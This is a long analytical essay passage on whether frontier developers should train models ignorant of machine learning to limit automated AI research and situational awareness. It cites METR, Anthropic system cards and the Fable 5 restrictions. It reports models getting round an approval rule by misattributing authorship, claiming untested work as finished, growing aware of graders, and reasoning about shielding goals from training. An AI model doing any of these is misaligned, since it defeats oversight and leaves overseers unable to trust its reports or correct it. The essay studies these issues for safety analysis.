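The most favourable case for an ignorant model is a task that can be scored automatically with little effort. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, used such a task in a small pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which is a short period of further training on a finished model. METR randomly gave each person either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

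Both models knew machine learning, and so the pilot can't show what that knowledge contributed. But a developer could describe a similar task without mentioning the subject. In machine-learning terms, an invented version might read: fine-tune this transformer until its validation loss falls below 2.0, as quickly as possible, without changing the data or the architecture. (Validation loss is the model's average error on text kept out of its training.)

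The same task can be described as a problem in numerical code. A program repeatedly adjusts 100 million numbers so that a formula fits the entries in one file more closely, and it stops when the average error on a second file falls below 2.0. The goal is to make it reach that threshold sooner without changing the files or the formula, and without using the second file to choose the adjustments.

Many of the useful changes need no knowledge of what the numbers are for.

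| Change | How an ignorant model could find it |
| --- | --- |
| Load the next entries while the chip processes the current ones | Ordinary programming |
| Group entries of similar length to avoid wasted work | Ordinary programming |
| Merge many small operations into a few large ones | Numerical programming |
| Use less precise numbers where precision matters little | Numerical programming and testing |
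| Make large adjustments at first and smaller ones later | Numerical programming and testing |
| Leave most of the 100 million numbers fixed | Probably needs machine-learning knowledge |
| Use a newly published rule for choosing adjustments | Needs the paper |

Leaving most of the numbers fixed works because earlier training has given them useful values. An ignorant model could see that the program loads the numbers from a file instead of starting with random ones. It might guess that they are nearly right, but it would have no strong reason to.

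A model ignorant of machine learning would spend longer tuning a network's settings. Four settings with five plausible values each give 625 combinations, which would take one machine 26 days at an hour per run. Testing the settings one at a time takes only 20 runs but can miss values that work well only together. A researcher who knows the field starts from values that worked for similar networks and may need only a handful of runs.

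The effect of this ignorance would depend on the program. Suppose the first four changes in the table cut the time from 60 minutes to 20, and the other three cut it further to 8. A model that found only the first four would make the program 3 times faster, while a model that found all seven would make it 7.5 times faster. A carelessly written program has plenty of ordinary waste to remove, but the training programs at a frontier company probably have much less, because specialists have worked on them for years.

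Disguising the task also takes work. Someone who understands machine learning has to rename every variable called "attention" or "tokenizer", strip the comments, and translate the results back. The rule about the second file also matters more than it would for an ordinary model, because an ignorant model could fit a network to its own test data in good faith, without knowing that this makes the score meaningless. Any model that knows statistics will recognise a program that fits a formula to data. It would learn something about how such formulas are fitted, though nothing in the task would reveal that the model is itself such a formula.

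### How much research AI systems now do

METR follows progress with a measure called the time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve to an AI agent's successes and failures. In a simple form, the agent's chance of completing a task that takes an expert t hours is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

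Here h is the time horizon, the length of task the agent completes half the time, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated time horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on METR's newest tasks with checkable answers. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that models usually matched or beat skilled people at coding and optimisation.

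The models did much worse where success depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). So even models with full knowledge of machine learning still do badly at the steps where that knowledge is hardest to replace. A developer who filtered out that knowledge would therefore lose less capability at those steps today than after the models improve.

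METR's time horizons are rough estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworks METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

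Figures from work inside the companies are lower. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the research tasks staff give them that would take a person two to four hours. Success varies a lot by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the systems that run finished models.

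Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such company data with extrapolations from METR's measure. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Requiring a higher success rate shortens any horizon (with k equal to 1 in the formula, 27 hours at 50% becomes less than 7 at 80%), but Naam used 80% for both sides, so this does not explain the gap. The most likely explanation is that a test task contains everything needed to solve it, while real research depends on a project's history and on things colleagues know but never wrote down. A benchmark would therefore probably overstate how well an ignorant model would do in real research.

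### Anthropic's assessments of its own models

In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reported the company's tests of Claude Mythos 5, including an assessment of whether the model had automated AI research. Anthropic's rules set two thresholds. A model crosses one if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. It crosses the other if AI progress speeds up dramatically, probably because AI is doing the research.

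Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had crossed neither threshold. The company had used the model heavily, and it did not seem close to replacing the researchers there, especially the senior ones. Overall capability was still rising at a roughly constant rate, and unpublished internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace, at least none that Anthropic could attribute to AI.

To illustrate the model's weaknesses, Anthropic used Claude to look for problems in 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version. In 41 of them, the model stated a guess as fact without checking it. In one case, while monitoring a new release, it reported no errors after searching for only one kind, and later undercounted the errors by a factor of 20. In 16 uses, it reported work as finished or tested when it wasn't. None of these mistakes comes from a lack of machine-learning knowledge. A model without that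 knowledge would presumably make them too, and would be less likely to notice when a number looked wrong.

Nine other uses involved working around a block. In one, the model had to merge code into a shared project that required two human approvals for code written by an AI but only one for code written by a person. The model followed a note in its memory files to put the user's name on its work, until a permission check stopped it. Filtering the training data would not have hidden the approval rule, because the model learned of it while doing the task. An AI system that does research inside an AI company encounters the company's oversight methods every day.

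In May, METR (2026), an outside reviewer, judged that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a weak survey of staff. By August, Anthropic publicly estimated that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below a factor of two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher.

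Anthropic's later system cards also moved away from the June picture of a constant rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites an estimate of at least 1.5 times the earlier pace in the card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in one for a Haiku model. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

In November, METR published the results of eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises them. METR thinks Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, although it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase in speed. It also found that AI could not yet, entirely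 on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model.

Readers cannot check much of this themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

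These estimates give a rough idea of how much progress would slow without AI's help. If progress now runs at twice the old rate and AI supplies 80% of the increase, progress without AI would run at 1.2 times the old rate, 40% slower than now. The same calculation gives a slowdown of 18% if progress now runs at 1.3 times the old rate, METR's lower figure, and 53% if it runs at 3 times the old rate.

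A self-ignorant model would slow research by less than the full 40%, because some of the help that models give is ordinary work. Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5, for example, to translate the prompts for a safety test and to add an optional setting to two coding tools. An ignorant model could do both, although the prompts would show it what a safety test looks like. It would find two of Anthropic's other examples much harder: investigating a new direction for steering a model and strengthening a system that runs evaluations. Even a quarter of the 40% slowdown would slow research by 10%, which a company racing its competitors would notice.

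### What the benchmarks would miss

Three well-known benchmarks directly test how well AI agents can do AI research. RE-Bench, from METR, has seven automatically scored engineering problems and compares agents with experts who had eight hours for each. MLE-bench, from OpenAI, uses 75 past competitions from the website Kaggle, in which the agent must train a model to make accurate predictions. PaperBench, also from OpenAI, requires an agent to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers by writing the code from scratch.

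Tests of this kind are becoming less useful for comparing AI systems with people. Anthropic's recent models have exceeded the best human results on many of the company's automated AI-research tasks, and Anthropic no longer relies on those tasks to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

These benchmarks would also measure ignorance unevenly. In PaperBench, the agent receives the paper, so an ignorant model would get part of the missing knowledge from the task. Many Kaggle problems could be solved with statistics, which a careful filter would leave in the training data. In RE-Bench's engineering problems, as in the fine-tuning example, much of the gain can come from ordinary programming. None of the three benchmarks requires an agent to choose a research question, so a model could do fairly well on all of them and still be a poor researcher.

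### An experiment that would measure the loss

Nobody seems to have tested a model deprived of machine-learning knowledge on AI-research tasks. A proper test would need three models of the same design, trained on the same amount of text. The first would be trained on unfiltered text. The second would have everything about machine learning and AI removed from its pretraining and post-training data. The third would have an unrelated subject of equal size removed, to show how much of any lost capability comes from having less varied text.

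The main obstacle is cost, because the models would have to be strong enough to do research. Those that Tice and colleagues trained could not have done so even if their training had included the missing text. A cheaper plan is to train sets of three models at several smaller sizes, give them simple tasks such as tuning a tiny network, and see whether the performance gap widens or narrows as model size increases.

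Each model would attempt AI-research tasks and a matched set from another field, such as speeding up a simulation of airflow. If F is the full model's score and I the ignorant model's, the loss specific to AI research is:

D = (F_AI − I_AI) − (F_other − I_other)

With invented scores of 60 and 25 on the AI tasks and 62 and 60 on the other tasks, the gap on the AI tasks is 35 points, of which D is 33 and spillover is 2.

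The researchers would then repeat the AI tasks with different kinds of help: the same problem rewritten as numerical code, a ten-page guide, a searchable library of papers, and finally further training on the subject. If the guide raised the ignorant model's score from 25 to 46, it would have closed 60% of the gap with the full model. METR's pilot suggests that a better measure than points would be the extra hours a person working with the ignorant model needs to match a person working with the full one.

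A model trained without machine learning knowledge will probably do only slightly worse than an ordinary model on automatically scored tasks once it has a guide, but much worse at interpreting ambiguous results. Tests that take an afternoon would miss most of that larger gap, so at least some tasks should be real projects lasting weeks, with experienced researchers judging the work without knowing which model did it.

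### Safety research needs the same knowledge

Alignment researchers train models, examine their internal workings and build tests that catch deception. They need to know how neural networks work to do any of this, and much of it requires the details that a filter would remove first. This was the first objection Millidge considered, and events since 2023 have strengthened it.

OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026 it announced that it had reached an earlier goal, a "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. One reason OpenAI gives in *Research acceleration* (2026) is that an automated researcher could also work on alignment and on defences against dangerous AI. If AI is already doubling the pace at which models improve, safety researchers who can't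 use it will fall further behind with every generation. Safety teams are smaller than the teams whose work they check, so they arguably need the help more.

The narrowest filter, which removes only details of how models are tested, has almost no effect on ordinary users, but nearly all the research it slows is safety research. It hinders a team that wants to train bigger models faster very little, because that work doesn't depend on knowing how anyone tests for deception. The broad filter at least slows both kinds of research.

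Millidge responds by proposing to screen the model while it is ignorant and teach it alignment research afterwards. A good argument for this order is that an ignorant model is less able to fake good behaviour. If it lies or grabs resources without knowing that anyone is testing it, the developer has caught a real problem before giving it any sensitive knowledge.

Good behaviour before the model is taught machine learning is weaker evidence, because the model may have lacked the knowledge to behave otherwise, and the teaching supplies that knowledge. The teaching is also further training, which can change the model's aims as well as what it knows. The developer would need to test the model again afterwards, and by then it could recognise the tests. Comparing its new answers with its earlier ones would help, since a sudden change would be a warning sign. But a model that had worked out what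 the developer was comparing could repeat its earlier answers.

How well a model can learn a whole field after pretraining is also uncertain. A few pages might teach it to build a chatbot, but a researcher needs the judgement that comes from a large body of work. The vintage model that learned to repair software through further training was so weak that its success provides little evidence about research at the frontier.

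The hardest problem comes from Millidge's own exception, that even a model taught machine learning should never see the exact test procedures. Finding flaws in those procedures is among the most useful things an AI system could do for safety, but people would have to do that work themselves or give it to a weaker model that they trust more. A weaker model may be enough for now, given that METR's staff found no use for the tests that today's models designed. Keeping strong models off this work would become a serious sacrifice once they could design good tests.

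The reply seems to hold for research that resembles ordinary engineering, such as running thousands of experiments on small networks, but not for work on the tests themselves.

### Whether slower AI research would be a loss

Many people who follow AI research closely disagree with the assumption above that more of it is good. Mowshowitz thinks METR's findings, naively extrapolated, suggest that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away, and he expects it to go very badly if it comes that quickly. Brinsa recounts that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. Anthropic also limits how much Fable 5 helps with building frontier models. Someone who holds this view would give AI research a negative weight in the formula for capability cost, so a model's failure at it would count as a gain.

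The best argument for slowing down AI research is that AI can speed up the research without speeding up society's response to it. If AI doubled the pace of both capability and safety research, safety researchers would be no further behind, but a law that takes two years to pass would arrive after four years' worth of progress at the old rate. Courts, regulators and the public would fall behind in the same way. They would regain some of that time if models couldn't help with either kind of research. Ignorance is also harder to reverse than a company policy, because the developer would have to retrain the model before it could help.

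However, a company that acted alone in training its models to be ignorant of machine learning would mainly slow itself. Its competitors would keep their automated researchers. The company most worried about safety would lose influence over how the technology develops, and might lose the income that pays for its safety work. OpenAI adds that faster research would make advanced AI cheaper for everyone, but does not conclude that rapid self-improvement is therefore worth pursuing.

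An agreement among all the leading companies would answer the point about competitors, and Millidge hoped for one, but compliance would be hard to check. Anyone can test what a public model knows about neural networks, but a company may never release the models that do its research. If the companies could agree to slow down and verify that they had, they could directly limit the computing power they use for research and let their safety teams keep a model that understands machine learning.

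## Which uses pay for frontier models

A model without machine-learning knowledge would fail mainly at AI research, so how much a company would lose by building one depends on how much that research is worth to it. The company's staff may value different uses from the ones customers pay for, and investors pay now for profits they expect later.

### What customers buy

Most people who use a chatbot are not programming. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, classified a large sample of messages from ChatGPT's consumer plans. Practical advice, information and writing made up nearly 80% of use, and programming 4.2%. By mid-2025, almost three quarters of messages were unrelated to work.

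Anthropic's customers use its models much more for programming. The *Anthropic Economic Index* report of September 2025 found that computing and mathematical tasks, mostly coding, made up 36% of conversations in the Claude app and 44% of traffic through the API, which lets other companies' software use Claude. About 5% of API traffic concerned building and evaluating AI systems. That category includes both shops testing their chatbots and laboratories training models, so only part of it needs deep knowledge of machine learning. Both studies are more than a year old, and the mix has probably shifted towards agents.

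Programming also earns more than its share of messages would indicate. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, a chat with 2,000 tokens in and 500 out costs about 4 cents. Before any discounts, a long coding job that reads 2 million tokens and writes 50,000 costs $18, the same as 500 such chats.

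Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share* attributes the year's growth largely to Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Business users who don't code bring in less, averaging under $75 a month on Anthropic's Enterprise plan, according to Rijo's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (2026). The same article reports that 11,900 customers spend more than $100,000.

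OpenAI has many more consumers than Anthropic, but its revenue has grown more slowly. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, put OpenAI's revenue growth at three to four times a year and Anthropic's at about ten times.

Neither company seems to publish revenue by type of task. The available figures suggest that customers pay mainly for programming and office work, which a self-ignorant model should do about as well as an ordinary one. The main exception is writing programs that call AI services, where it would do worse, but giving it documentation would make up much of the difference.

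### What developers gain from their own models

A company that uses its model to build the next one gets a benefit that isn't counted in its sales. If METR is right that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, and that AI causes most of the increase, the benefit is large. But Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

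Faster research leads to sales because customers can switch to a better or cheaper model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 matched or beat Fable 5 on tests of coding agents at roughly half the cost per task. A competitor three months behind would have had to charge about twice as much for the same work or accept a much smaller profit.

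Anthropic's revenue allows a rough estimate of what a delay could cost. The company reported run-rate revenue, which is what it would earn in a year at the current pace of sales, of $81 billion as of October 31, 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). If that revenue would double over the next year, and all of the growth depends on better models, a one-month delay would leave revenue about 6% lower than without the delay. At October's rate, that is a loss of about $4.5 billion a year. If only a tenth of the growth depends on better models, the loss would be roughly $450 million a year.

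A month is a plausible delay. If ignorance slowed research by 10%, the low estimate given earlier for a self-ignorant model, the company would fall a little over a month behind in a year. The gap would grow by about the same amount each year after that.

Anthropic has told investors much the same thing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) examines the document that the company had to publish before selling shares to the public. On Mowshowitz's reading, the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Anthropic has reasons to make its technology sound decisive when raising money, but it is also legally responsible for what it tells investors, and OpenAI has a similar plan for an automated researcher.

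### What investors expect

In November 2026, Anthropic priced its shares at a valuation of more than $1.4 trillion, about 17 times its run-rate revenue. Investors at that price are mostly paying for future sales.

EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, with about half of the spending due by the end of 2030. The total equals 11 years of revenue at October's rate. Anthropic can meet these commitments only if its sales keep rising quickly, so a training method that slowed its research would worry investors even if no current customer noticed.

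Investors want the company to stay ahead, but they do not necessarily want every model to understand machine learning. Many may not care whether the model customers use is the same one that helps with research. They might even prefer that customers' models could not help a rival. Anthropic tried to restrict that kind of help in June.

### The Claude Fable 5 restrictions

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It also gave a small group of approved organisations the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, under the name Mythos 5. The launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), said that requests on some dangerous topics would go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and that this happened in less than 5% of sessions.

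Another restriction appeared only in the 319-page system card, not in the announcement. Willison (2026) quotes the passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Anthropic would limit Fable 5's effectiveness when someone asked for help developing frontier language models, such as building a pretraining pipeline, connecting many computers for training, or designing chips for machine learning. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

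Anthropic would make Fable 5 itself less effective instead of passing the request to Opus 4.8, and users would not know when this happened. Anthropic could alter the prompt, retrain a small part of the model, or use steering vectors, which are numbers added to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.

Anthropic said it worried that Fable 5 would speed up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already forbade using Claude to build competing models, but such a rule mainly restrains people who intend to obey it. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) suggests a reason for the secrecy. People trying to get around a safeguard often try thousands of prompts and use each visible refusal as a clue, whereas a slightly worse answer gives them much less information.

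However, users can't report a mistaken restriction they don't know about, so the secrecy would have deprived Anthropic of the complaints it needs to correct its classifiers. The essay adds that many safety researchers do work that is close to frontier model development, such as studying how training shapes a model's behaviour. Those its writer spoke to couldn't tell whether the restriction would apply to them, so they hesitated to use Fable 5 at all. A restriction on 0.03% of traffic could therefore deter many more people than it affected.

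Protests began within hours, and Goldman (2026) collected several in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, thought the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, objected that someone using AI to study Alzheimer's disease might get worse help with the AI part of the project. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, asked in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* why Anthropic had not sent these requests to a weaker model, as it did for other risky subjects.

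Anthropic apologised on 10 June and published a revised system card the next day. In the Claude apps, flagged requests now went to the latest Opus model, and the user saw a notice. On the API, Anthropic blocked flagged requests by default and gave a reason, but customers could choose to have an older model answer instead. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop the restriction entirely.

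Anthropic warned that the new, visible restriction might catch more harmless requests. A commenter on the essay about silent safeguards was moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper, which is not obviously frontier development. The revised card omits the 0.03% estimate, so that figure describes the hidden restriction that Anthropic abandoned within days. The visible one may well have affected more traffic.

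It is unclear whether the later models keep the limit on model development. The introduction to Fable 5.1's system card and Anthropic's November announcement of Fable 5.2 describe safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the public and restricted versions of the newest model differ "primarily" in those two fields. This does not prove that Anthropic dropped the limit, since the launch announcement for Fable 5 also left it out.

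### What the Fable 5 figures measure

Fable 5 understood machine learning, and Anthropic restricted how it used that knowledge on a narrow set of requests. It could still explain a neural network, help build a customer-service chatbot or train an image classifier. A self-ignorant model would be worse at all of these. The restricted requests made up 0.03% of traffic, while building and evaluating AI systems made up 5% of API traffic in 2025. Anthropic measured the two figures in different ways, so they give only a rough idea of how much more use a self-ignorant model would affect.

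The 0.03% estimate also measures traffic rather than revenue. At average prices, that traffic would bring in about $24 million a year if October's rate continued. The organisations that develop frontier models are probably heavy users, so the true figure could be several times higher, but it would still be far smaller than the estimated cost of a month's delay in Anthropic's own research.

Rival developers may have valued this help far more than they paid for it. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told the South China Morning Post that Chinese developers might now find it "nearly impossible" to use Anthropic's latest model to speed up their own work. This helps explain why Anthropic would give up a small amount of revenue to deny competitors a possibly large advantage.

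The case is weak evidence of how customers would react to an ignorant model. Revenue kept rising after June, but few customers had a reason to notice the restriction. The protests came mostly from researchers and were partly about secrecy, which a developer could avoid by disclosing what it left out of the training data.

The restrictions also made the model harder for outsiders to test. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench, a programming test, the fallback rate was 100%. Fable 5 had safeguards on several subjects, so the limit on model development may have caused few of these failures. A model trained without knowledge of machine learning would be easier to test in one respect, because all its answers would come from the same model. But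 an outside group measuring how much such a model could speed up AI research would also need access to any version that had this knowledge.

### The cost by customer traffic and by value to the developer

The table applies the formula for capability cost to a model trained without any text about AI but given documentation and web search when it needs them. All the numbers are assumptions. The customer weights roughly follow the usage studies, and the developer weights are based on AI research making up an assumed 30% of the model's value to the company that built it.

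| Use | Drop in performance | Weight by customer traffic | Weight by value to developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation, writing and office work | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Ordinary programming | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Software that calls an AI service | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Questions about AI | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Training and studying models | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Capability cost (C) | | 0.018 | 0.134 |

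The model loses less than 2 points of performance when its uses are weighted by customer traffic, but more than 13, over seven times as much, when they are weighted by value to the developer.

Slightly more than half of the customer figure comes from spillover onto conversation, writing and ordinary programming. If the drop on those uses were 3 points instead of 1, the total would double to about 0.036. The experiments on filtered models can't rule out the higher figure.

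The developer figure depends almost entirely on the weight given to AI research. In the customer column, research would need a weight of only about 3.4% to contribute as much to the capability loss as all the other uses combined. A company that believes its survival depends on automating research will give it far more weight than that, and even a company that doubts this would probably give it more than 3.4%.

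A filter that removed only the details of tests and oversight would give a very different result. Suppose it lowered performance on research by 2 points and affected nothing else. C would then be 0.0002 when uses are weighted by customer traffic and 0.006 when they are weighted by value to the developer. A company could accept even the larger loss, though most of it would fall on its safety researchers.

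The 3% of traffic that goes to software calling an AI service could also put more than 3% of sales at risk, because a large customer that wants one model for everything might choose a competitor's for the sake of its few projects that involve AI. The risk would grow if companies kept adding AI to ordinary software.

### Whether useful awareness will be built anyway

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether models might fake good behaviour during training, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith argues that situational awareness, a model's understanding of its own situation, is very useful for many of the tasks people want advanced AI to do. Training strengthens whatever helps a model succeed at its tasks, so it can produce this awareness even if nobody intends it, and developers may also train for it directly. The information a model needs is already in its training data. Carlsmith therefore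 expects at least some kinds of advanced AI, such as systems that carry out real tasks while connected to the internet, to become aware of their situation unless developers actively try to prevent it.

The argument is convincing for agents. An agent that books travel works better if it knows which accounts it can use and that it is a program acting for a particular person, may misremember a flight number, and will lose its notes when the session ends. A company that sold an agent without this knowledge would lose customers to one whose agent had it.

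But customers need only some parts of this awareness. Knowing how Anthropic tests for deception, or which internal signals its overseers monitor, doesn't make the travel agent more useful. It needs only a little knowledge of how language models work, and a page of instructions could supply most of that. The commercial pressure that Carlsmith describes is therefore a strong reason to avoid complete self-ignorance, but hardly a reason to avoid the narrowest filter.

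Training creates a separate pressure, unrelated to customers, because a model that works out how a grader scores its answers can get higher scores. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 became more aware of being graded as training went on, and that this awareness was lower in ordinary use. Even if a developer removed every document about grading from the pretraining data, the model could still learn about grading from its rewards. This supports Carlsmith's point that awareness can arise by default, and it means that a developer who filters the data would also have to change how it trains and grades the model afterwards.

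Carlsmith's conclusion also depends on developers making no active effort, and data filtering is one such effort. Whether developers filter depends on how much they expect to lose by it, and that depends more on competition than on the technical drawbacks.

### How competition changes the choice

A company that trained its only model to be self-ignorant would bear the full developer cost, 0.134 in the example, while its rivals bore none. Some of the safety benefit would go to everyone, since an accident with a badly behaved model could harm people who never used it. The precaution is therefore a poor trade even for a company that takes the risk seriously.

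By Mowshowitz's reading of the share filing, Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. Slower research could lose it the lead, while hosting evaluators is a small burden.

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed the opposite of the Fable 5 policy. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), he suggested that the company with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else could. The leader would then stop pulling ahead, and Howard argued that this would stop the frontier from advancing.

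The proposal would prevent one company from using its own model to build an unbeatable lead, but it would not necessarily stop progress. The leader's staff could continue their research without the model or with an older one, and rivals could use the best model to catch up and overtake the leader. The restriction would then pass to the new leader. No leading company has an obvious reason to accept this penalty for success voluntarily.

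### A joint agreement

An agreement among the leading companies would spread the cost, but its effect would depend on which models it covered.

If the agreement covered only models sold to the public, each company would lose about 0.018 in the example, and none would gain an advantage over the others. Outsiders could check compliance, and the companies would give up little because they would keep fully informed models for their own research. But the agreement would then leave out those research models, which have the most access to the companies' code and computers and could do the most harm through deception.

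An agreement that also covered internal models would deal with that danger, but companies would have to give up much more. Each would also have a strong reason to cheat, because it could pull ahead of all the others by secretly keeping a capable research model. Such an agreement would become less stable as the benefit from automated research grew, so it would be easier to reach before AI does most of the research than afterwards.

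A narrower agreement looks more practical. The companies could agree to keep details of their tests and oversight methods out of all training data, including data for internal models. They would give up very little, and each would benefit if the others did the same, because a description of one company's test on the public web can end up in every company's training data. They could share lists of documents to exclude without revealing how they train their models.

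### A ban on recursive self-improvement

A law could directly reduce the value of research help. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wants Congress to ban recursive self-improvement, and Reason reported in November 2026 that he considers it a priority for the next Congress. If a ban stopped companies from using AI in any AI research, that use would drop out of the developer column. With the remaining weights rescaled to sum to 1, the cost of ignorance would fall from 0.134 to about 0.019, almost the same as the customer figure, because the ban would already have removed the research benefit.

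How much of this happened would depend on the law's wording. A ban on AI systems that improve themselves without human involvement would still let companies use models to write code, run experiments and suggest ideas while people made the decisions. AI can't yet do the most important parts of this work alone, so companies would keep most of the current benefit and most of their reason to train models that understand machine learning. A ban on all AI assistance would remove that reason, but it would also stop people from using AI to study and test AI systems unless the law exempted safety research.

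Under a strict ban, a company could use its model's self-ignorance as evidence of compliance. It could show an inspector that the model knows nothing about training neural networks and so would be poor at improving itself. This evidence would be imperfect, because the model might relearn the subject from documents supplied later, and the company might have another model it did not show. An inspector would probably learn more from records of how the company used its computers.

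A US law would also leave foreign developers free to continue. American companies might lose their lead over time, which would add to the pressure to weaken the law or define the banned research narrowly. An international agreement would reduce that pressure, but governments would find it hard to verify.

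## Ways to withhold the knowledge from some models and keep it in others

In the example above, AI research accounts for about nine tenths of what a developer loses by making its models self-ignorant. A company could therefore keep machine-learning knowledge in the models that do research and withhold it from the rest, or withhold so little that performance doesn't fall much in any use. Restricting what an informed model does, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, isn't a substitute because it leaves the knowledge in the model.

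### Removing only the details of tests and oversight

Removing only these details, but from every model, would lose the least capability. Cam Tice, first author of *Alignment Pretraining*, argued for this in November 2026, at least for potentially dangerous models. Tice considers it technically feasible and thinks it could make metagaming less useful. It may also help developers stay able to catch alignment failures in the short term.

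Metagaming is reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor a task, rather than about the task itself. As OpenAI uses the term, a model can do this without deciding whether it is in a test. It might follow a user's instructions because a monitor could catch a violation. Narrow removal wouldn't prevent this reasoning, but a model that suspects a monitor exists is much less dangerous if it doesn't know that the monitor reads the commands it runs but not the files it writes.

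Cam is confident that the removal would be somewhat useful, but says this view relies heavily on intuitions and conceptual arguments, and wants more experiments before making a formal recommendation. Geodesic Research is working on some. In its earlier trial with Redwood Research, a model kept its general machine-learning knowledge after narrow filtering, which suggests that the removal would cause little loss of capability.

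Authors can help by adding a canary string, a unique code that developers can search for, to documents they want kept out of training data. This depends on each author knowing about the practice and using it, so a developer would also have to look for unmarked papers, benchmark code and forum posts. News stories and blog posts that repeat the same details are harder to find.

The two examples that open Cam's post show how much this filter would leave behind. One comes from Højmark and Newman's *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (2026). While reading transcripts from standard tests of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, they noticed that it sometimes considered how its actions would affect later training. It reasoned, for example, that training might reinforce a misaligned action and make similar ones more likely. It seemed to be protecting goals it took to be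 its developers', but a model with bad goals could protect those in the same way.

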